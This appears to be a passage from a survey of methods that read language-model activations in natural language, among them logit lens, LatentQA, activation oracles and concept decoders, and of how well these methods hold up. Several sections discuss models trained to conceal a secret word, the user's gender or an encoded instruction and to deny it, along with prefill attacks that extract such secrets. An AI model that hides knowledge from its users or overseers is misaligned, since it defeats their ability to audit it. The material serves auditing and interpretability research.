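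The task of shortening a trace comes closest to testing what an answer depends on. The researchers keep the last five sentences of a partial trace and a few earlier ones, delete the rest, and measure how far the probabilities of Qwen's answers shift. Which single sentence they delete can matter as much as deleting 95% of the earlier reasoning. The most important sentence was often at the beginning, where methods based on the model's attention seldom selected sentences. Trying each candidate can find that sentence and show that the answer depends on it, but doesn't show how the model uses it.

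A reader could in principle supply the missing reason, for example that Qwen stopped because a different method had confirmed its result. But none of the nine tasks scores the reason. Their labels record what the model did or how its answers changed, so a reader that made the right prediction with an invented reason would score as well as one that gave the true reason.

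## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A linear probe can answer only the question its training labels define. If a language model could take activations as input, an engineer could ask it a new question about each case, such as why a model is about to reply in Russian, and get the answer in a sentence. Training such a reader requires activations paired with correct descriptions, which are not readily available. The earliest methods avoided this problem by not training a reader.

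### Reading activations without training a reader

Before a language model picks its next token, it normalises the activation from the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

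p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the matrix, and p shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried methods of this kind on a model that assumes its user is a woman but denies knowing this. In their examples, which they picked for clarity, the activations pointed strongly to a female user while the model denied knowing the user's gender.

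The logit lens needs no labels and can reveal words that nobody was looking for. But it outputs a ranked list of single tokens, which doesn't show how concepts relate any better than a set of separate probes does.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, have the model describe an activation in whole phrases. The researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into a second run, at a placeholder in a prompt that asks the model to repeat or describe the placeholder's content. The model continues as if the inserted content were part of the prompt. For example, an activation from the end of "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" might lead it to write "Paris". However, an activation from a middle layer doesn't resemble the vectors that early layers normally receive. The model was not trained to interpret such input, so its answers can depend heavily on the wording of the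 prompt and the choice of layer.

### LatentQA: making questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) dealt with this weakness by fine-tuning the reader on activations. The fine-tuning required questions with known answers, which they got by controlling what the target model had been told.

The researchers start with a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, add a user's message and let the target model respond. A second language model, which can see the system prompt, writes questions and answers about the assistant. A question about the assistant's tone, for example, might have the answer "Formal and professional". The researchers then collect the target's activations from the system prompt, the user's message, or the message and response together. When they leave out the system prompt's activations, the reader can't copy the answer from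 the instruction's tokens. It has to use what the attention modules have carried forward to later tokens, just as Apollo's deception probe did.

The reader begins as a copy of the target model. The researchers put the activations in place of the reader's own at the start of a prompt, followed by the question, and adjust the reader's weights to make the correct answer more probable. For an answer of n tokens, they minimise

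loss = −[log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)]

where p(aₜ) is the probability the reader gives to the answer's t-th token after seeing the activations, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The target model itself does not change.

In one test, the target model played a persona from a hidden system prompt. The trained reader recovered the persona more accurately than SelfIE or GPT-4 did. Another test covered six relations. For example, the reader had to name a country's currency from activations of the country's name. It scored higher than linear probes on five of the six. However, Pan and colleagues took the probes' scores from the Patchscopes paper, so the comparison doesn't show how well probes would have done with the same data and effort.

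The training answers are also less reliable than a probe's labels. They correctly describe the system prompt, but nobody checks whether a given activation contains the detail that the answer gives. If the detail is missing, the reader can lower its loss only by learning to guess it.

### How activation oracles are trained

LatentQA's reader was trained on one kind of question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) combined three sources of training data because they wanted a reader that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in its training.

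| Training data | Examples | Source of the activations | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | Pan and colleagues' conversations | An answer in words |
| Classification | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets, such as film reviews and true or false statements | Yes or no |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs | The tokens before or after the activations |

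The classification examples could also be used to train probes. Karvonen and colleagues turned the labels into questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write roughly 20 wordings for each task. In two thirds of these examples, the oracle receives only one activation, because it could often answer by recovering the words if it had activations from the whole text.

In context prediction, the oracle receives the activations for a stretch of text and must write the tokens just before or after it. The task needs no labels, so the amount of training data is limited only by the amount of text available. The target tokens never overlap with the original stretch, so the oracle cannot succeed merely by decoding the tokens at the positions it receives. But this task, which supplies 60% of the training data, still trains the oracle to reconstruct nearby text.

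#### Inserting the activations

A prompt with three activations from layer 18 might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The three question marks after the layer number are placeholders. Once the prompt has passed through the oracle's first two layers, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

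The bars denote a vector's length. Dividing v by its length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as the oracle's own activation, h. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), the lengths are 5 and 20, and h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The result would be the same with v = (0, 2). The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its length, and researchers can feed it vectors from any layer without rescaling them by hand.

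Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they changed the formula.

#### Cost and range

The million examples contain about 65 million tokens in total. To save computation, Karvonen and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. Switching off the additional weights turns the oracle back into the target model, so one copy of the model can both supply the activations and learn to read them. Training took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

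A greater disadvantage is that each answer requires several passes through an entire language model, which is more computation than the target model used to produce the activation. But the engineer can ask a new question without a new training run. A summary of the work from Anthropic likens oracles to probes "on demand".

Training on more varied data improved the oracles. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on system prompts alone, on system prompts and classification, and on both of these plus context prediction. The full mixture scored highest in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Having more examples accounted for only part of the improvement, since most scores still rose on Qwen3-8B when they held the total at 400,000 examples and gave 60% of it to context prediction.

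The oracle's ability to reason is also a risk. In an example from Anthropic, a model's activations represent several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could read those details and infer the conclusion itself. It might then report that the model represents the user as Irish, which would be wrong even if the user is Irish. Non-linear probes carry the same risk, but an oracle can do far more computation.

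### Finding a word the model will not say

In the game Taboo, a player gives hints about a word without saying it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 language models trained to play it, each with its own secret word from a list of common nouns. In the training conversations, which never contain the secret word, the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for more. The model has to infer the word to give good hints, and it must not confirm the word even if a user guesses it.

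Cywiński and colleagues built Taboo models of this kind on Gemma 2 9B and included them in a benchmark for uncovering information a model has learned but does not reveal. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data so that the fine-tuning wouldn't leave an unrealistically obvious mark on the activations. They also checked that the models had learned their secret words by asking them for hints about any word of their choice. The models tended to choose the secret one.

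Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the ordinary Gemma 2 9B, which had no secret word. They then prompted a Taboo model to reveal its secret word, and it refused. When they inserted the activations from that prompt into the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?", the oracle gave the correct word in 21% of cases. The best earlier method that used the model's internals was based on the logit lens and reached 4%.

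An accuracy of 21% is far above chance, because the oracle had to produce the word without a list of options. It named a factor nobody had labelled, which probes cannot do. But the question already specified that there was a secret and that it was a word, and an auditor who suspected nothing would not have asked it. Nearly four out of five answers were also wrong, and nothing in them indicated that they were guesses.

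The gap between 21% and 4% also reflects differences in how the two methods were tested, not only in how they read activations. Cywiński and colleagues scored the logit lens indirectly, by giving its top tokens to Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, which had one guess. Karvonen and colleagues reused the published score instead of rerunning the method. They describe 20 Taboo models, while Cywiński and colleagues mention only three words, "gold", "moon" and "flag", so the two scores may not cover the same secrets.

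The choice of tokens mattered as much as the choice of method. An oracle trained only on system prompts scored 4.4% when given the activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only those from the token that opens the assistant's turn. The fully trained oracle also did noticeably better with that single token. Researchers who know the secret words can test which token works best, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a real audit may have no correct answers to check against.

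### Other secrets and black-box methods

The benchmark has two more kinds of secret. The User Gender model, also built on Gemma 2 9B, was trained on 500 first-person questions about matters such as health, with answers that always suited a woman or always suited a man. It denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The Secret Side Constraint model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an extra instruction with each question, such as to reply in three sentences. The instruction is in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but refuses to reveal it.

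| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier white-box method | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| User's gender | 97% | Lower than the oracle (based on SAEs) | No better than the oracle |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | Better than the oracle |

Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the opening of the assistant's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead, on the theory that training taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Cywiński and colleagues found that attacks of this type beat the logit lens and SAEs in all three settings.

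The oracle matched or beat them on two. In the exception, the encoded instruction is in the prompt and the model has learned to decode it, so getting the model to write out the decoded text reveals the secret. The oracle also needed GPT-4.1 to extract the instruction from its chatty answers on this task. The oracle's score may partly reflect its own skill at decoding, since Llama 3.3 70B could already read some Base64 before fine-tuning.

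These comparisons suggest that an auditor should first try the attacks that take little effort. An oracle is more useful when those attacks fail, or when the auditor wants evidence that does not depend on what the model can be tricked into saying.

#### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning. They trained six models, half of them based on Qwen3-8B and half on Gemma 2 9B, to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted the original's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. What the two models have in common largely cancels out, which leaves

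v = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They fed the oracle these differences for the first ten tokens and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's answers and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Another model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

The agent with the oracle and the agent with Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering, both scored about 2. Agents with only black-box access scored slightly lower. Activation Difference Lens needed about 100 runs to find the right steering strength for each model. The oracle needed no adjustment, although it had never been trained on differences between activations.

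A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the advice, such as finance, but didn't recognise that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider 2 close to the maximum, because only one of the six models misbehaved notably outside its subject. But their grading scheme awards 3 for naming the subject and hinting that something about it is off, and all six models still gave bad advice within their subject. A good description could therefore have scored higher. The difference between "this model learned about investing" and "this model learned to recommend reckless investments" is what matters for safety.

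In all these tests, the oracle was trained to read activations from a version of the model that had not yet acquired the secret or the unwanted behaviour. An auditor of a commercial model may not have such a version, since some unwanted traits could arise in the first phase of training.

### Vague answers and invented details

Karvonen and colleagues mostly ran their tests on models deliberately trained to have one trait. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on more ordinary behaviour, mainly the reasoning of Qwen3-32B.

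Many of the oracle's answers were too general to be wrong. The researchers questioned the oracle at 77 points in the model's reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic, and a language model judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered "its calculations", which is true of almost any mathematical problem.

The oracle's more specific answers were often confabulated. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, it answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", which also involves counting arrangements. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it answered that the model lacked information about the number of fish caught on the first day and was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

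#### Three tests that nearby text cannot solve

A correct answer can also be misleading, because the oracle's training may lead it to reconstruct the words near an activation and answer from those. Jakkli and colleagues, who call this text inversion, therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby words do not reveal the answer.

The simplest case was arithmetic. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle received the activations from just before the answer. The oracle repeatedly output the same few numbers, mainly 10 and 12, whether the correct result was 138 or −8369, and it did no better on 1 + 1. The researchers note that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's alternative answers, but they did not test this rigorously.

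For the second task, Jakkli and colleagues chose disputes on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's verdict. The model's written reasoning defended the new verdict without mentioning the user. Given the activations of a full response, the oracle separated responses with a hint from those without one with an AUROC of 0.60, and elsewhere it was closer to 0.55. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. The test set contained only ten responses of each kind, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle could be fairly useful or useless.

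The third task gives clearer evidence. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 logic puzzles in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from the model's reasoning on the complete versions and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle received the activations for these phrases in both contexts. It reported missing information in 59% of cases when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete, and gave the same verdict on 53 of the 54 phrases. It almost never named the missing fact. The researchers do not report a probe for this task, so the activations for these phrases may not carry the difference at all.

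#### Why a model changes its mind

The most practical test concerned backtracking, when a reasoning model stops and reconsiders. The researchers took 2,000 reasoning traces on arithmetic and selected 2,300 turns whose cause was not obvious from the preceding text. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of them. About 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

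They then edited some of the traces to change the reason for the turn but kept the words at the turn the same. In one trace, the model was checking that 17 × 23 is 391 by using the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits. It updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time its new answer repeated a word from just before the turn.

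#### Answers without any activations

An oracle can also answer from what it learned in its own training. Qwen models have learned facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but their answers often deny or withhold them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the Uyghurs. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts when given Qwen's activations, and in 7 of 9 when given none. It is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it has learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to mention them.

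The samples are tiny, but they show how easily a correct answer can be mistaken for evidence that the oracle has read the model's activations. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every evaluation without activations as a standard check. If the oracle answers just as well without them, its success is not evidence about the target model.

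#### Where the oracles worked

The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. In predicting the previous token of a reasoning trace, they had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a language model given only the same text. Given four possible reasons for a change of direction, the oracle picked the right one 66% of the time and the text-only model 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

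In the most striking success, the researchers steered the model with a "pirate" vector too weak for a language model reading the output to detect any change. The oracle still described the model as contemplating the mysteries of the sea. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to steering explains the oracles' good results on specially trained models. Narrow fine-tuning may shift all of a model's activations in one direction, much as a steering vector does, and oracles are good at detecting such shifts. The unrelated chat data used to train the Taboo and User Gender models should weaken the shift, but nobody has shown that it removes it entirely.

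### Better training and repeated questions

Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, examined these complaints. They blame much of the vagueness on the LatentQA questions. Activations often don't contain the details of a long system prompt, so training on questions about those details rewards the model for plausible guesses.

To make the replacement data, a language model splits one of the target model's reasoning traces in two and writes a question about the second part, such as which method the target model will try next. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. The oracle thus has to learn something about how the target model's reasoning will continue.

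They made three other changes. The oracle now practises predicting text on the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages. It receives activations from five neighbouring layers, about 60% of the way through the model, instead of one. And they doubled the strength of the injection, so that

h′ = h + 2|h| · v/|v|

AObench, a set of eleven tests built to measure the effect of the four changes, includes Taboo, sycophancy, backtracking and the tasks on hidden numbers and missing information. One test gives the oracle the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The original recipe had a combined score of 0.244, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435.

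Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. Its score for giving specific rather than vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Confabulation at first got worse with the new questions, because more specific claims have more chances to be wrong, but the score for avoiding it rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes. They wrote both the benchmark and the training data in response to the same complaints, so the oracle would probably improve less on tasks they did not have in mind. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge rewarding specific and accurate answers. This improved some scores and lowered others, and the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

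#### Sycophancy again

Bauer and colleagues also argue that the original oracle was better at detecting sycophancy than it seemed. On their version of the task its accuracy was 0.50, exactly chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Their preference still varies, and one can measure it as

score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

This score can rank the responses well even when the oracle says "No" to all of them.

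This does not fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who had already reported AUROC rather than accuracy. They may have calculated it from the oracle's stated answers, in which case a bias towards "No" would have pushed it towards 0.5. The two studies may also differ because of their test data, or by chance, since the earlier one had few examples. A score of 0.83 also does not prove that the oracle recognises sycophantic reasoning, because a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty reached the same figure on the related task by Ivanova and colleagues. An engineer who relies on the difference between two logits is using the oracle as a probe, since the output is a number and the engineer has to choose a cut-off.

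The original oracle also did better when it saw more activations. On backtracking with Qwen3-8B, its explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it saw only the last activation, and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when given the full text. The oracle may have read something in the activations that the text does not show, or its training may have made it better at such questions.

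#### Asking ten times

Oracles' answers seldom indicate uncertainty, but an engineer can estimate it by randomly sampling several answers to the same question. Bauer and colleagues tried this on Taboo, asking for each secret word ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% without this filter to 94.3% among accepted answers, but only 19.4% of the items had an accepted answer.

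For 1,000 items, the filter would accept 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. Without it, there would be 466 right answers mixed with 534 wrong ones, and no way to tell them apart. An auditor who has to follow up every lead would usually prefer the filtered set, even though the filter also discards about 283 correct answers.

The filter works when wrong answers vary more than right ones. This seems likely on Taboo, where an oracle that finds no word in the activations could name any of hundreds. The filter would not have helped on the arithmetic problems, where the oracle repeatedly answered "10" or "12". Ten identical answers would have passed, even though they were unrelated to the number the model was about to write. An oracle's answers can agree because of its own biases or assumptions, not only because of what is in the activations.

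## Do readers describe the model or only its input? The PersonaQA test

A reader can give the same specific, correct answer ten times out of ten and still reveal nothing about the target model beyond what its prompt contained. Suppose one of the English prompts that got a Russian reply mentions a flight to Moscow. Given the activations, a reader says that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker. The model may do so, but the reader could also have recovered the word "Moscow" from the activations and inferred itself that the user speaks Russian.

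This is text inversion. The engineer already has the prompt, so any language model could have made the same guess from it more easily. She may also mistake the guess for a finding about the model and stop looking for the real cause. Probes that rely on text that gives away the answer have a similar weakness, but a reader is a language model and can also add facts it learned elsewhere.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

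In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether readers reveal privileged information, meaning information that one could not learn by prompting. They tested Patchscopes, which uses an untrained reader, and Pan and colleagues' LatentQA reader.

They began with the six relations from Pan and colleagues' test, such as a country and its currency. As a control, they gave an ordinary language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA reader and the control both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the reader averaged 61% and the control 68%. Patchscopes did much worse, averaging 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral.

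Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for the reader to work from recovered text, since equal scores do not prove that it does. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of all tokens, the model reconstructed texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. With only the last token's activation, its best score was 13. In one such case, it turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure of the phrase but gets the name wrong.

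Li and colleagues then gave the full reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same share as the LatentQA reader. Text inversion could therefore explain the reader's entire score on this benchmark. The risk of inversion is greatest when a reader receives the activations of a whole prompt, because a single activation preserves much less of the wording.

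*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses text inversion to answer questions about an activation. One model reconstructs the text from the activation, and another answers questions using only the reconstruction, so an engineer can read the text that each answer is based on. However, the method would probably miss any conclusion that the target model has reached but that doesn't appear in the text.

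A reader can also take its answer from the question. In one test by Li and colleagues, the target model had processed a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The LatentQA reader named the New Zealand dollar when they asked for the monetary unit, but agreed when they stated in the question that the currency must be the shekel.

### Planting facts that only the target model knows

To test whether a reader's answers draw on the target model's knowledge or the reader's own, researchers need facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They used language models to turn each profile into 250 biographies and 250 interviews, then fine-tuned only the target model on these texts.

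For the test, the target model processes only "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the reader has to supply an attribute. Text inversion can recover the name, but the rest has to come from somewhere else. The dataset has three versions:

- In the original version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
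- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The table shows how often the LatentQA reader gave the right answer for five of the attributes, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. For the third column of scores, the target had learned the shuffled facts, but Li and colleagues marked the answers against the original ones.

| Attribute | Original facts | Shuffled facts | Shuffled target, marked against original facts | Fantasy facts |
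|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 49% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

The reader would look fairly informative if it were tested only on the original facts. It named the right country for 72% of the people, compared with 36% for an ordinary model that saw only the name. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which ignored anything after the first 20 tokens and so penalised the ordinary model's wordier answers.

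In the shuffled version, when the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the reader still tended to give the answer that suits his name. Its answers about country of origin matched the original facts 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that readers' answers often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target's.

The wrong answers could also come from what the target model itself learned about names in its original training, which fine-tuning on shuffled facts may not have erased. Its activations may still represent "Aziz" as a Pakistani name, in which case the reader would have described them correctly but missed the planted fact.

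Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled facts, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it produces one output for each of the reader's 32 layers and is marked correct if any of them contains the answer. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions 32 times without activations, and it scored 19% on both under the same rule.

#### What a probe found in the fantasy version

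The target model had learned the fantasy facts. When Li and colleagues had it complete sentences about the invented people, it was right 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But although the facts were in its weights, they may not have been in the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

To check the activations, the researchers made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and up to ten possible values per attribute. They trained linear probes on 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. That is about 60 correct answers out of 240 (six attributes for each of 40 people), where guessing would get about 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

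Both readers scored zero. Li and colleagues had even fine-tuned the LatentQA reader on the fantasy facts about some of the people, so its training data included the made-up words. They confirmed that it had learned these facts before they trained it to read activations, but it may have lost some of them during that training. The probes also had an easier task, because they had labelled examples of exactly this problem and only had to choose from a short list, while the reader had to write out a word such as "Zephyrball". Even so, a linear probe could extract some information about the planted facts from the activations, and the readers failed to report it.

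#### The revised version

Li and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, keeping the main conclusion and adding checks. In one, an untrained reader that had not learned the shuffled facts gave the right attribute 1% to 3% of the time, whether or not the target model had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%, depending on the layer. The reader apparently must have learned a fact before it can report it, but then its answer doesn't show which of the two models the fact came from.

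The revision also makes Patchscopes look less reliable. Its average on the benchmark of six relations rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers changed only the order of the computations. They now call readers potentially promising and direct much of their criticism at how readers have been evaluated.

### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PersonaQA test with their activation oracles, which had more varied training than the LatentQA reader. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own, with 100 invented people, shuffled attributes and 500 texts per person. As in their other tests, they had trained each oracle to read only the ordinary model, not the copy fine-tuned on the invented facts.

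On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, accuracy reached 35%. More varied training data doesn't explain the higher score, because oracles trained on less varied data did about equally well on Haiku. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle mattered.

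Because the attributes were shuffled, an oracle could not have reached these scores by recovering the name and guessing what suits it. It could still have guessed common answers, such as "football" if many of the invented people like football, and a trained oracle may give such short answers more readily than an untrained reader. Running the oracle without activations would measure this effect. Common guesses are a weaker explanation for the results on a version of the test with two options per question. In that version, the fully trained oracles clearly beat both untrained readers and oracles trained only on questions about system prompts, on all four models.

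#### Why 14% is hard to judge

A score of 14% would be poor if the activations contained all the planted facts, but close to the best possible if they contained one in six. Researchers would normally train a probe to estimate how many of the facts the activations contain, but in the rebuilt dataset often only three to five people share a favourite food or sport, which is too few to train one.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore point to the 25% that probes reached in the study by Li and colleagues. That figure comes from a different model and made-up attributes with at most ten possible values. It also can't be a general upper limit, because the oracle for Haiku scored higher.

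The planted knowledge is also brittle. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored close to chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the same facts as yes-or-no questions. The models seem to have learned to complete certain kinds of sentence but not to use the facts in other ways. A prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" doesn't mention food, so a model may never retrieve "pizza" while processing it. In that case, the fact stays in the weights, where a reader of activations can't find it. An oracle that guesses "pasta" is still confabulating, but the right answer wasn't in the activations.

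Asking the model for the fact could make it retrieve it, but just before the model answers, "pizza" is its likely next word, which the logit lens could read without a trained reader. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they listed a person's attributes and ended the prompt with "Their name is". A reader that had not learned the shuffled facts never produced the full name. At late layers it gave part of the name in up to 14% of cases, apparently because the target model was about to write the first name. Li and colleagues recommend using the logit lens for this purpose.

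### Keeping the words the same

AObench, the benchmark by Bauer and colleagues, includes another test for text inversion. It gives the oracle activations for the same tokens taken from different contexts and checks whether the answers differ in a meaningful way. A reader that only decodes those tokens would give the same answer each time.

Bauer and colleagues consider this a relatively clean test and report that their new training recipe significantly improved results on it. They also used a similar swap as one of the criteria for rewarding oracles in their reinforcement learning experiments. Jakkli and colleagues used the same idea in their logic puzzles, on which the original oracle failed.

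A different answer may still be wrong, so this test needs to be combined with an accuracy check. It also doesn't fully rule out text inversion. Activations for the same words differ because the attention modules have carried forward information from different earlier texts, and a reader could recover some of that text and answer from it. The test therefore shows that the reader uses more than the words at the positions it receives, but the extra information may still come from the prompt.

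To exclude this as well, researchers can keep the text the same and change the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this with models trained to give hints about a hidden concept. In one condition, 100 prompts ask for a hint, but the experimenters force every model to give the same neutral reply. The text is then identical whatever the hidden concept is, so anything an oracle learns about the concept must come from the activations.

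*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a positive result from this kind of comparison. It applies a reader trained on an ordinary model to three copies of that model fine-tuned to play Taboo, each with a different secret word. The reader gave a different answer for each copy. Text inversion cannot explain the differences, because the user's message and the chat format were the same for all three.

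In both Taboo and PersonaQA, the model learned the information during fine-tuning, and the prompt doesn't contain it. But a Taboo model has to use its secret word to produce good hints, whereas a PersonaQA model doesn't need to represent pizza when it processes a name. This may be why readers have done better on Taboo.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Most of the readers discussed so far began as copies of the model they interpret. This choice makes sense if a model can explain its own internals better than another model can, which is a second meaning of privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests this by keeping the target model fixed and fine-tuning a copy of it and various other models to explain it.

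The explainers learn to answer three kinds of question about the target:

- what a feature inside it represents
- how its output changes when experimenters replace some of its activations with those from another run
- how its output changes when they remove part of the input

On all three, the copy of the target explained it better than other models did, including more capable ones. The study also used this advantage to train explainers with less data.

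The more similar an explainer was to the target, the better it explained the target's features. This suggests that a copy benefits from representing information in the same format as the target, rather than from any special self-knowledge. For questions about changes to the input, a copy also has a simpler advantage, because it can carry out much of the target's computation itself. It could therefore predict the new output correctly without being able to describe how the target produces it.

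Readers from a different model family than the model they read seem to have trouble with the format. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama. For a text describing paella as characteristic of the Balearic Islands, a Llama reader gave the islands as the dish's place of origin, while the Ministral reader gave "Japan". Li and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate failures and concede that they may not have trained the Ministral reader well enough.

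Using a copy of the target model as the reader makes activations easier to read but harder to interpret with confidence. The copy has nearly all the information the target has, so a correct answer could come from either model.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues found a related effect in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained language models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than that of the models they had learned to explain, but only if the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained models' own behaviour.

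That is an advantage when a model explains itself. But an auditor often applies a reader based on the original model to a fine-tuned copy. If the same effect occurs in readers of activations, the reader may describe the original model's behaviour and miss what fine-tuning changed, much as the LatentQA reader still placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan.

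## Predictive Concept Decoders: answers that pass through a list of concepts

When a LatentQA reader or an activation oracle answers that the user speaks Russian, an engineer cannot see what in the activations led to that answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, built a reader whose answers pass through a list of concepts that the engineer can check. They described it in *Predictive Concept Decoders* and also presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

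A Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) has two parts. The encoder reduces each activation to 16 concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, a language model, receives these concepts and a question about the target model's behaviour. It doesn't receive the original activations, so any information it gets from them must pass through the concepts. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

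This restriction is called a bottleneck, and the idea comes from concept bottleneck models. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that make predictions through concepts people can ideally understand. Such a model might identify the species of a bird in a photograph. A PCD uses the same idea to explain a different model.

### From an activation to an answer

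For an activation h, the encoder computes one score per concept:

s = w·h + b

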